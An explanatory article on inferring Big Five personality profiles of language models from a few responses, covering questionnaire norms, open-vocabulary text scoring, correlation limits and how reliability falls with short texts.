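# Inferring Big Five personality profiles of language models from a few sampled responses

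## The Big Five, language models and the inference in question

The Big Five are five broad dimensions on which people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires, but software can also estimate them from a person's writing. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

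Suppose someone asks a chatbot five questions: how to word a complaint to a landlord, whether a sauce will keep overnight, what caused the First World War, how to calm a nervous friend, and why its previous answer contained a mistake. The five answers are courteous. One opens with an apology, another offers sympathy, and none shows irritation or worry. The questioner rates each answer from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, averages the ratings, and reports that the model is high in agreeableness (4.6) and low in neuroticism (1.4). Whether these scores mean what a person's personality test scores mean depends on what a trait score is, how a chatbot produces an answer, and several assumptions that connect the two.

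### The five traits and how a questionnaire scores them

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, unlike a passing state such as a bad mood. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) describes each of the Big Five traits with a few adjectives. Extraverted people are outgoing, talkative and active; agreeable people are trusting, kind and generous; conscientious people are self-controlled, responsible and thorough. People high in neuroticism are anxious, depressive and touchy, and people high in openness are intellectual, artistic and insightful. A person's scores on the five traits make up their profile.

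One widely used questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory-2, or BFI-2, which Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, developed from an older and shorter test. It has 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who...", and respondents mark each one from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Twelve statements belong to each trait. (The BFI-2 uses the labels "negative emotionality" for neuroticism and "open-mindedness" for openness.)

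Six of the twelve agreeableness statements describe an agreeable person, such as "Is compassionate, has a soft heart", and six describe the opposite, such as "Starts arguments with others". The scorer reverses the answers to the opposite six by subtracting each from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all twelve. This balance corrects for the tendency of some people to agree with any statement. Someone who marks 4 for every statement gets six 4s and, after the reversal, six 2s. These average to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the habit of agreeing does not raise the score.

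Each trait is also broader than its name suggests. Soto and John divide agreeableness into compassion, respectfulness and trust, with four statements for each. Five polite chatbot answers provide plenty of evidence about respectfulness but almost none about trust, which the BFI-2 measures with statements such as "Is suspicious of others' intentions". The questionnaire always covers all three parts, while a handful of answers to whatever questions came up can miss some of them.

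The test also has shorter versions, with 30 and 15 statements. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the test's official page, recommends the full form for most studies because it is more reliable and valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between subjects rather than measurement error. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure and supports the conclusions they draw from it.

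Other people can fill in the form too. Soto and John had friends and romantic partners rate some of their participants on the same statements. Someone who scores a chatbot from its answers is a similar observer, but has five texts to go on instead of a long acquaintance.

### Why a score needs a comparison group

A raw average of 3.7 means little by itself. In the sample of 1,000 people whom Soto and John recruited over the internet, agreeableness averaged 3.68, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 0.64. Negative emotionality, another name for neuroticism, averaged 3.07, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A person who scores 3.7 on both is therefore about average in agreeableness but about 0.7 standard deviations above average in neuroticism, which is higher than roughly three quarters of the sample if the scores follow a bell curve.

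The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of personality test statements, suggests a rule of thumb for turning such numbers into words. Scores within half a standard deviation of the average count as "average", and scores beyond that as "low" or "high". If scores follow a bell curve, about 38% of people are average, 31% are low and 31% are high. The IPIP also advises against sorting people into types such as introvert and extravert, since each trait is a continuum.

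Whether a score is above or below average can depend on the comparison group. Soto and John's internet sample averaged 3.92 on openness and their student sample 3.66, so a score of 3.8 is below average in the first and above average in the second. For this reason, IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* advises against ready-made norms and recommends comparing people with their own group, for example students with the rest of their class. A chatbot has no obvious comparison group. An agreeableness score of 4.6 would be higher than about nine in ten of the scores in the internet sample, but it could be unremarkable among chatbots whose developers all trained them to be courteous.

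### What a correlation of 0.4 looks like

Most evidence on whether text reveals personality consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one set falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where the two have no linear relation, to +1, where they rise together in a straight line. To check a method of scoring personality from text, researchers typically correlate its scores for many people with the same people's questionnaire scores.

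Li (2018), in *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)*, repeats an example that makes *r* = 0.4 easier to picture. If the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.4, a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. With no correlation at all the chance would be 50%. The conversion is

P = arcsin(*r*)/π + 0.5

and it assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve.

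The same reasoning applies with text scores in place of the fathers and questionnaire scores in place of the sons. If the two correlated at 0.4, about 37 of every 100 writers whose text looked more agreeable than average would score below average on the questionnaire. For a writer whose text scored two standard deviations above average, the best guess would be a questionnaire score only 0.8 standard deviations above average. A correlation of this size can help find patterns across thousands of people, but it leaves a great deal of doubt about any one of them.

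Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If a scorer rates every writer one point too high on agreeableness, the correlation doesn't change, because the order of the writers and the gaps between their scores stay the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a single score of 4.6 is accurate.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the book's simplified example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes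 new probabilities for the next position. If it draws "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77.

The chance that the text continues "all the" is then 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, so roughly one run in three begins that way. Each token becomes part of the context for later ones, so small differences at the start can grow. If a chatbot's answer happens to open with "I'm sorry", further apologetic sentences become more likely, but another run on the same question may never apologise.

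The software could instead pick the most likely token every time, in which case the same context would always give the same text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers avoid this with large models because the results are generic and often repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, with higher values making it more random.

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. The software usually places a system prompt before it, which sets the model's role and tone and which the user normally does not see. The 1,700-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, included the statement that in casual or emotional conversations Claude "keeps its tone natural, warm, and empathetic". Prompt framing is the broader term for everything about how someone asks: the wording, the order, any instruction to play a role, and the surrounding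 context. A transcript is one recorded exchange with a model, used as one sample of its text.

A warm answer can therefore come from training or from the system prompt, and a reader of five transcripts sees the same courteous sentences in either case. Developers train chatbots on pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. This training changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities. The resulting warmth is present in every conversation, at least as a tendency, whereas warmth that comes from a line in the system prompt lasts only while the line is there, because prompting doesn't change the parameters.

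### The seven premises

Getting from "these five answers read as agreeable" to "this model is agreeable" takes seven premises.

1. Words carry information about traits. People with different questionnaire scores must also write differently, in ways that a reader or a program can detect.
2. A short text carries enough of that information. A pattern that is visible across thousands of a person's words may disappear in a single paragraph, where the topic settles most of the vocabulary. An answer about the causes of the First World War leaves little room for kindness.
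3. The scorer reads the information accurately. The scorer may be a person, a program that has learned from rated examples, or a second language model. If the second model works without any training on rated examples, the method is called zero-shot scoring. Any of them could take good manners for agreeableness.
4. A scale that psychologists built for people applies to a model. The BFI-2 contains statements such as "Keeps things neat and tidy", and its averages come from human respondents.
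5. The score survives resampling. If someone asks the same question again under the same settings, the new answer should earn about the same score.
6. The score survives a change of prompt. It should hold when the user is curt, when the questions come in a different order, or when the system prompt assigns a different role.
7. The score predicts what the model does elsewhere. A model that earns 4.6 for its answers about landlords and sauces should also behave agreeably in situations that the scorer never saw, such as a long task with an impatient user.

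Anyone who estimates a person's traits from an email already relies on the claims about words, length and accurate reading. Evidence from human writers cannot settle whether the scale also applies to models. The claims about resampling, prompts and other behaviour have human counterparts, since people also vary from day to day and from one setting to another. But a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, which makes some of the premises much easier to test on models than on people.

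Showing that one premise holds does not show that the others do. If the software always picks the most likely token and the scoring rule is fixed, the same question gets the same score every time, but this repeatability is no evidence that the score measures agreeableness. A scorer could also be very accurate on human essays while the chatbot's score drops from 4.6 to 2.5 when the system prompt changes.

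### Three conclusions that people draw

"The model is high in agreeableness" can mean three different things, and they need different amounts of support.

A profile may only describe the texts, saying, for example, that these five answers are courteous and calm. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), which tested language models as personality scorers, used a prompt that asked for this kind of description: "You are evaluating the content of the text, not the person." The line was included because many models refuse tasks that look like psychological assessment, but it also clearly separates describing a text from describing its author. A description requires little more than a scorer who reads accurately, and it stays true even if the model never writes that way again.

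The inference may be a ranking, in which one model is more agreeable than another. Human norms matter less here, because the comparison group consists of other models. A ranking requires that all the models answer the same prompts, that the scale means the same thing for each of them, and that the gap between two models is larger than the differences that chance and prompt framing produce. Five answers give little assurance that the last condition is met. Suppose model A averages 4.6 and model B averages 4.3. If just one of A's answers had been curt and scored 3 instead of 5, A's average would have dropped to 4.2 and the order would have reversed.

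It may instead be a claim about a lasting disposition, which is what the word "trait" normally implies. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six characteristics that many psychological frameworks require of a personality trait. A trait is internal to the person, relatively stable over time and consistent across situations. It also captures differences between individuals, influences and predicts behaviour, and aptly summarises how someone behaves. A claim this strong needs all seven premises, and it also requires the trait to be internal to the model. A model could earn the same high score in every test while its warmth came entirely from a system prompt that its operator can rewrite in a minute.

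## How open-vocabulary methods estimate traits from words

Researchers can most easily test whether words carry information about traits by studying people, because they can collect both a person's writing and that person's answers to a questionnaire. There are two main ways to turn the writing into numbers. Closed-vocabulary methods count words in categories chosen in advance, while open-vocabulary methods use the data to find which words, phrases and topics are associated with a trait.

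### Counting words from fixed lists

The closed-vocabulary program that psychologists use most is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each of its word lists. The 2015 version has 73 lists covering about 6,500 words. Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, give the example "computational linguistic analysis is a useful psychological consideration". Two of its eight words, "analysis" and "consideration", are on the list for cognitive processes, so the sentence scores 25% in that category.

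Researchers correlate these percentages with questionnaire scores, and some links recur across settings. Studies reviewed by Schwartz and colleagues found that people high in neuroticism use more words for negative emotions in diaries and college assignments. Eichstaedt and colleagues found the same on Facebook.

LIWC counts a word regardless of its meaning in context. The 2007 version treats "sick" as negative, although many young people use it as praise. One of the most frequent words on its list for friends was "honey", which usually means the food. A few common words can also dominate a list. In the friends category, two or three words produced half of all the counts. Eichstaedt and colleagues found no such mismatches in meaning among the most frequent words of the 2015 lists, but they still advise researchers to check which words drive a result.

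### Letting the data choose the words

A fixed word list can't reveal a link that its designers did not anticipate. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research on 406 bloggers, in which people who wrote "hug" more often tended to be more agreeable. LIWC had no category for physical affection, so counting words by its categories would have missed this link.

Schwartz and colleagues introduced the term "open-vocabulary" for analyses that start from the words people use. They correlated the Big Five questionnaire scores of about 75,000 Facebook users with their use of every word and phrase that at least 1% of the users had written. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you" more often, while introverts wrote more about computers, reading and Japanese cartoons. People low in openness used more shorthand such as "2day" and "ur". Phrases also separated meanings that single words blur. For example,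 people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of" as well as "sick".

Open-vocabulary methods need a lot of data, because most words are rare and a program that tests thousands of them will find some links by chance. Schwartz and colleagues showed this with gender, which is more strongly linked to language than personality is. After they corrected for chance findings, a sample of 50 people yielded no words or phrases that distinguished men from women. Samples of 500, 5,000, and 50,000 people yielded 7, 1,489, and 13,152. They consider a fixed word list better for a small sample or for testing a specific theory about a few words.

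With enough data, the open vocabulary predicts traits better than LIWC categories do. Schwartz and colleagues fitted their models to three quarters of the users and tested them on the rest. Predictions from LIWC categories correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the trait, while predictions from words, phrases and topics together correlated at 0.31 to 0.42. Adding LIWC categories to the open vocabulary did not improve the predictions.

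### From Facebook posts to 51,060 numbers

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, developed this approach into a method for scoring individuals. They used Facebook status messages from 71,556 users of myPersonality, an application for taking psychological tests. Each user had written at least 1,000 words, with an average of 4,107, and had answered between 20 and 100 questionnaire items from the International Personality Item Pool. The users' median age was 20, and 63% were female.

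Park and colleagues trained their scoring model on 66,732 of these people and tested it on 4,824 others. The separate test group matters because a model with tens of thousands of measurements per person can always find patterns that fit the people it was trained on. Only patterns that also hold for new people show that words carry information about traits.

The software first splits the messages into words, keeping emoticons and spellings such as "omg" intact. It then searches for phrases of two or three words that occur together more often than chance would produce. The measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

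PMI(phrase) = log [ p(phrase) / (p(word 1) × p(word 2) × …) ]

The fraction in the PMI formula divides how often a phrase occurs by how often it would occur if its words were independent. Park and colleagues kept phrases whose PMI was more than three times their number of words, so a two-word phrase needed a PMI above 6.

Suppose "happy" makes up 1 in 1,000 words and "birthday" 1 in 2,000. If the two words occurred independently, "happy birthday" would appear once in 2 million places. If it actually appears once in 4,000, it is 500 times as common as chance predicts. The natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2, is the phrase's pointwise mutual information (PMI), and the software keeps the phrase because this value is high. "Of the" is far more frequent, but both of its words are so common that they often appear together by chance. If the pair occurs only five times as often as chance predicts,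 its PMI is 1.6 and the software drops it.

The software divides each count by the person's total number of words, so that people don't get higher values just because they post more. Park and colleagues kept the 24,530 words and phrases that at least 1% of users had written. They recorded each one both as a relative frequency and as a yes-or-no value for whether the person had used it.

Topics are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. A statistical procedure called latent Dirichlet allocation finds them without any information about who wrote what. One of the 2,000 topics contained "human", "beings", "nature", "spiritual", "existence" and "universe". A person's use of a topic is a sum over all the words that the person wrote:

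p(topic | user) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | user)

Here p(word | user) is the share of the person's words that are this word, and p(topic | word) is the probability that an occurrence of the word belongs to the topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "spiritual" belongs to the philosophical topic with probability 0.30 and "reality" with probability 0.10. If these words make up 0.2% and 0.1% of a person's words, they add 0.30 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0007 to the person's score for the topic. Because the score sums over all the topic's words, it can reflect an interest in philosophy even if the person uses each word only once or twice.

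Two values for each of 24,530 words and phrases, plus 2,000 topics, make 51,060 numbers per person.

### From numbers to a trait score

Many of these numbers are useless for estimating a given trait, and many others are redundant. Park and colleagues first removed those that had little or no correlation with the trait. For agreeableness, this left 4,671 relative frequencies, 6,070 yes-or-no values and 1,420 topics.

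They then combined the remaining numbers into principal components, which are weighted sums of numbers that rise and fall together. If people who write "church" also tend to write "blessed" and "pray", one component can represent all three. This left 5,106 components for each trait, a tenth of the original count.

The last step fits a weight to each component so that the weighted sum comes close to the questionnaire score. Park and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

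Σ (questionnaire score − predicted score)² + λ Σ *w*²

The first sum runs over people and measures the prediction error. The second runs over components and penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a rare word could get a very large weight because three people who used it happened to be very agreeable. Each of the five traits has its own set of fitted weights.

A toy version with three features shows the arithmetic. All of its weights are invented, and every quantity is in standard deviations above or below the average user:

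predicted agreeableness = 0.10 × thanks − 0.20 × swearing + 0.08 × family topic

Ana thanks people a lot (+1.5), swears a little less than average (−0.5) and often writes about her family (+1.0). Her predicted score is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.33, or about a third of a standard deviation above average. Ben matches her on thanks and family but swears much more than most people (+2.0), so his score is 0.15 − 0.40 + 0.08 = −0.17.

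Ana's predicted score is much closer to the average than her writing is, as the best guess always is when the correlation is weak.

The real model is harder to interpret than the toy because each component blends many words. Park and colleagues call it a "black box" and looked afterwards for words that correlated with its scores. High extraversion scores went with "party", "stoked" and "pumped", while low scores went with "computer", "book" and tentative words such as "probably" and "suppose". None of these correlations was strong (they ranged from 0.13 to 0.33), and each score adds up a great many of them.

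### How well the scores match questionnaires and friends

Among the 4,824 people whose data was not used to train the model, text scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness, and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The mean was 0.38. Chance is not a plausible explanation with a sample this large, so the premise that words carry information about traits holds for Facebook users. The correlations are modest, though, since two questionnaires for the same trait typically correlate above 0.70.

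Part of the gap comes from the questionnaires. The mean correlation was 0.34 among people who answered 20 items and 0.41 among those who answered 100, presumably because longer questionnaires have less measurement error. This does not explain the whole gap, since a 336-item questionnaire did not raise the correlation further.

Park and colleagues also compared the text scores with friends' ratings of 745 of the users, a check that did not rely on self-report. The text scores correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.24 on average. In this group, users' own answers correlated more strongly with the text scores (0.39) than with the friends' ratings (0.32). This comparison favors the text scores because the friends answered only two items per trait. In other studies, ratings by people who know someone well correlate with self-reports at 0.40 to 0.60. Averaging the text score with the friend's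 rating raised the correlation with self-report to 0.45, so the two sources contain partly different information.

Text scores also had some of the correlations with other measures that a trait score should have, but most were weaker than those of questionnaire scores. The questionnaire score for conscientiousness correlated with a test of impulsiveness at −0.43, while the text score correlated with it at only −0.10. For extraversion, the text score correlated with the number of Facebook friends at 0.23, slightly more than the questionnaire score did (0.18). Many of the other measures were questionnaires too, which gives self-report an advantage in this comparison.

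A text score may represent some parts of a trait much better than others. Park and colleagues had questionnaire scores on narrower traits for 348 users. The text score for agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.41 and with trust at 0.36, but with sympathy at only 0.20 and modesty at 0.18. The text score for conscientiousness correlated with cautiousness at only 0.08.

Newer methods have changed these results surprisingly little. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers that a program learns from the words around it. The older Word2Vec gives a word the same numbers everywhere, while BERT, a neural network from 2018, gives "play" different numbers in a sentence about football and one about the theatre. Eichstaedt and colleagues compiled results for several methods on the myPersonality data:

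| Trait | LIWC 2015 | 2,000 topics | Words, phrases and topics | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The column for words, phrases and topics repeats the results of Park and colleagues. The BERT figures look slightly better only because they are corrected for measurement error, which raises a correlation to what it might be with error-free measures. Without the correction, their mean would be nearer 0.3 than 0.4. Word2Vec averaged 0.37 with the same correction, and the estimate from a meta-analysis of predictions from social media was 0.35. BERT uses only 768 numbers per person, compared with more than 10,000 for the open vocabulary,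 but it does not extract much more about personality from the same posts.

### Why the five scores overlap

A profile is useful only if its five scores measure different things. The average absolute correlation between different traits was 0.19 for questionnaire scores and 0.29 for text scores. The text figure is not far below 0.38, the correlation between a text score and the trait it estimates.

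The overlap was largest between agreeableness and conscientiousness, which correlated at 0.17 on the questionnaires and 0.44 in the text scores. Park and colleagues attribute this to shared vocabulary. People high in either trait use words such as "great" and "wonderful" more often, while people low in either use words such as "damn" and "bullshit" more often. The program includes every word that helps to predict a trait, even if it already uses that word for another trait. If the toy equation for conscientiousness also gave swearing a weight of −0.20, Ben's swearing would lower both of his scores by 0.4.

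Removing the shared words would separate the traits better, but Park and colleagues expect it would also make each score less accurate. They built the model for accuracy, so they kept those words.

The same problem would affect a chatbot's profile. Courteous answers full of "great question" and "happy to help" could produce a high score for conscientiousness as well as agreeableness, even if the chatbot had done nothing thorough or careful. The two scores would then look like separate findings, although both came from the same pleasant words.

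### One person and many people

A correlation of 0.38 means that text scores account for 0.38², or about 14%, of the variation in questionnaire scores. The rest is prediction error, and its typical size is

√(1 − 0.38²) ≈ 0.93 standard deviations

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of people score within 1.96 times this distance of their predicted score, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Ana's predicted agreeableness was 0.33. If the toy model were as accurate as the real one, her questionnaire score could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to +2.1, which is roughly the 7th to the 98th percentile.

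Someone who had never seen Ana's posts could guess that her score is the average for everyone, with a 95% range of 1.96 standard deviations either way. Reading thousands of her words narrows that range by less than a tenth. On the BFI-2's 1-to-5 agreeableness scale, using the spread in Soto and John's internet sample, the range would shrink from about 1.25 points either way to 1.16.

The error in trait estimates falls slowly as the correlation between text scores and questionnaire scores rises. At 0.43, the best correlation for any trait, the typical error is 0.90 standard deviations, and cutting it to half a standard deviation would require a correlation of 0.87. More posts from the same person would remove only part of the error, because text scores from different half-years correlate with each other at about 0.70, much more strongly than they correlate with questionnaire scores.

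The same method can be quite precise about groups. Suppose people in one city are half a standard deviation more agreeable than people in another, and the method works equally well in both. With a correlation of 0.38, their text scores should differ by about 0.19 standard deviations. A researcher who scored 1,000 people in each city would almost certainly detect this difference, because it is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). But if the researcher picked one person from each city, the one from the more agreeable city would have the higher text score only about 55% of the time.

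Averaging over many people removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that a whole group shares. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, shows why this matters in practice. He collected 17 million comments from more than 10,000 Reddit users, some of whom had posted their Big Five results. Models trained on these comments predicted Big Five scores with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, but predicted age with correlations of up to 0.7 and identified gender more than 90% of the time.

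Age and gender are much easier to detect in language than personality is, and they can distort the trait scores. Young people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a program could wrongly score as low conscientiousness. A comparison between students and pensioners could then show a large and statistically significant difference in "conscientiousness" that is partly due to slang.

### Outside Facebook posts

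Park and colleagues warn that their model may not work well outside social media, or even for other kinds of writing on Facebook. They call for validating it again before applying it to private messages or Twitter, or else retraining it on the new kind of text. Gjurković's results on Reddit suggest that retraining can work, with similar or somewhat lower accuracy, but they do not show that weights learned on one site work on another.

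Words can change meaning between settings. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "crude", which may be negative in a student essay but is neutral in a report about crude oil. People's reasons for writing also change. A status message has no set subject and goes out to all of a person's friends, so people write about what occupies them. Much of what the software detects is this choice of subject, such as extraverts mentioning parties and introverts mentioning computers.

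A chatbot seldom chooses the subject, so if its answer contains the word "party", that is most likely because the user asked for help with one. The Facebook weights would still treat the word as a sign of extraversion, although it would be better evidence about the user than about the chatbot. Style, such as how often a writer says "thank you" or hedges with "probably", might carry over better than subject matter. But even these habits have known links to traits only among people. To test those links in chatbots, researchers would need a separate measure of the chatbots' traits, like the questionnaires Park and colleagues had for people.

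## How much text a reliable estimate needs

Park and colleagues scored Facebook users who had each written at least 1,000 words, and half of them had written more than 2,900. Five chatbot answers can easily total only 200 words. The second premise is that a text this short still carries enough information about its writer. Psychologists have long had tools for checking this, because shortening a questionnaire raises the same problem.

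### True scores, errors and reliability

Classical test theory, the standard framework for questionnaire scores, treats every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (Van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's "true score" as the average score they would get if they took the test again and again under identical circumstances. For text, it is the average score a program would give to many samples of the same person's writing, and the error is the difference between one sample's score and that average. If a program wrongly scores good manners as agreeableness in every sample, that mistake is part of the true score.

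Across a group of people, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

With a reliability of 0.70, 70% of the variation reflects repeatable differences between people. The other 30% depends on which words they happened to write in the sample. The typical size of the error is called the standard error of measurement, or SEM:

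SEM = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of measurement is 0.55 standard deviations. On the BFI-2's agreeableness scale, this is about 0.35 points, given the spread in Soto and John's internet sample. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of observed scores fall within 0.69 points of the true score.

### Scoring the same person twice

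Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers score two samples from each person and correlate the two sets of scores. If the samples are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the correlation equals the reliability of one sample. A split-half test divides one body of text in two, while a test-retest study takes the samples from different times.

Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How social media expression can reveal personality*, ran a split-half test on 682 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. They sorted each user's posts by date and split them into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. The scores from the two halves correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the trait. This is high, but every user had posted more than 500 times. The odd-even split also puts neighbouring posts in opposite halves, so a holiday or a miserable week affects both halves equally and raises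 the correlation between them.

Park and colleagues used a stricter design. They divided their test group's posts into four six-month blocks, from July 2009 to June 2011, and scored people only in blocks where they had written at least 1,000 words. Scores from consecutive blocks correlated at 0.70 on average. Conscientiousness was the most stable trait (0.76) and neuroticism the least (0.62), with agreeableness at 0.65. Scores from the first and last blocks, which were at least a year apart, correlated at 0.61 on average. Big Five questionnaires usually have retest correlations between 0.65 and 0.85.

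The drop from 0.70 to 0.61 suggests that people's lives or traits changed. Such changes probably also caused some of the disagreement between consecutive blocks. If so, 0.70 slightly understates how reliably a block describes a person's writing at the time.

Running a scorer twice on the same text is a much weaker check, because it measures the scorer's consistency but not whether another 200 words from the same person would get a different score. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), three runs of the language model GPT-4o mini agreed closely, with coefficients from 0.81 to 1.00 for the five traits. But in a comparison of different text lengths, the model's estimates correlated with people's trait scores at no more than about 0.22.

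### Why rare words make short texts noisy

A few words make up most of any text. Zipf's law describes the pattern: the probability of a word is inversely proportional to its rank in order of frequency. For English, Eichstaedt and colleagues give the approximation

P(word of rank r) ≈ 0.1 / r

The most common word, "the", therefore makes up about 10% of a text and the second most common about 5%. The 1,000th most common word occurs once in 10,000 words. In the Facebook data, 96 words accounted for more than half of everything people wrote. Most were function words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, which appear in text on any subject.

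Eichstaedt and colleagues found 56 pronouns in a random sample of 500 words, but only 11 words for negative emotions. If people chose each word independently, the pronoun count would typically vary by about 7 (13%) from sample to sample, and the negative emotion count by about 3 (30%). Someone who uses negative emotion words a fifth more often than average would write about 13 of them in 500 words instead of 11, a difference smaller than the typical variation between samples.

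Estimates based on single words are much less reliable. Park and colleagues point out that "depression" is a strong sign of neuroticism but a rare word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that most people write it once in 50,000 words and a very anxious person once in 5,000. About 96% of the anxious person's 200-word samples will still not contain it. In the few that do, it makes up 1 word in 200, which is 25 times the person's usual rate. A program that multiplies word frequencies by fixed weights will usually miss the sign and occasionally overcount it.

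*LEX-EC* (2026) found this pattern in a comparison of single Facebook posts, student introductions on a forum, and essays, which averaged 17, 89 and 672 words. Words from several emotional categories were missing from more of the Facebook posts than of the essays, but when a category did occur in a post, it sometimes made up a large share of the words. (The three sets also differ in genre, so length may not be the only reason.)

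### From 1,000 words to 200

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a text becomes *k* times as long, the differences between people's true scores stay the same, while the variance of the errors falls to 1/*k* of its old value because errors in different parts of the text partly cancel. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives

new reliability = *k* × old reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

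For the Weibo users, *k* = 2 turns the half-text figures of 0.84 to 0.88 into 0.91 to 0.94 for all of a user's posts. The formula also works for shortening a text. If Park and colleagues' 0.70 holds at 1,000 words, then *k* is 0.2 for a text of 200 words, and its reliability is

0.2 × 0.70 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32

The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Words | Reliability | SEM, in standard deviations | 95% range around the true score |
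|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.90 | ±1.8 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.83 | ±1.6 |
| 500 | 0.54 | 0.68 | ±1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.55 | ±1.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.35 | ±0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.20 | ±0.4 |

The standard deviations are for scores from texts of the same length. At 200 words, more than two thirds of the variation between writers' scores is noise. Increasing the length from 200 to 1,000 words adds 0.38 to the reliability, but increasing it from 3,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.08.

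These figures are probably optimistic, because 1,000 words was the minimum for a block and many users wrote more. If the typical block had 2,000 words, the reliability of 0.70 would apply to that length, and the formula would give only 0.54 for 1,000 words and 0.19 for 200.

The formula also assumes that all parts of the text are comparable and that their errors are independent. Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, found problems with both assumptions. He used an older version of LIWC to compare tweets, business emails and posts on a company's internal sites. Average use of 54 of its 68 word categories differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between these sources, and swearing was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business texts. Adding emails to a sample of tweets would therefore change the sample's average word use as well as its length.

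Haber also found that messages written close together resembled one another and were further from the person's overall average than messages picked at random. Someone who tweets about an exam all week repeats the same few words, so the hundredth tweet of that week adds less information than a tweet from another month. The words in one chatbot answer are similarly related because they all address the user's question.

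Reliability depends on how much the group varies as well as on the amount of text. Suppose chatbots differ from one another in agreeableness only half as much as Facebook users do, but the errors at 1,000 words are the same size. Halving the spread of the true scores cuts their variance to a quarter, from 0.70 to 0.175, while the error variance remains 0.30. Reliability falls to 0.175 / 0.475, or about 0.37. The 0.70 figure describes young Facebook users, and we can't assume it holds for chatbots without knowing how much chatbots differ.

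### How much accuracy more text can buy

A score full of random error cannot correlate strongly with anything, and classical test theory gives the size of the effect. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the score's reliability estimates what the correlation would be without the error. Park and colleagues' text scores correlated with questionnaires at 0.38 on average, for people who had written about 4,100 words. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.91 at that length, so an endless supply of posts would raise the correlation only to

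0.38 / √0.91 ≈ 0.40

Lower reliability reduces the expected correlation. At 200 words, it is 0.40 × √0.32, or about 0.23. Short texts therefore greatly reduce an already modest accuracy, while very long texts barely improve it. The Weibo scores show that reliability can be much higher than accuracy. Scores from the two halves of a user's posts agreed at 0.84 or more, but scores from all the posts correlated with questionnaires at only 0.44 to 0.48.

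### Experiments with less text

Haber took people who had written a great deal, scored all their text with a LIWC-based method, and compared the result with scores from smaller pieces of it. If someone was at the 35th percentile for extraversion on the whole text and at the 50th on a piece, the error was 15 percentile points. The average error fell below 10 points at about 4,000 to 5,000 words. For tweets, 200 were enough. Keeping the error small for 95% of people, instead of on average, took far more text.

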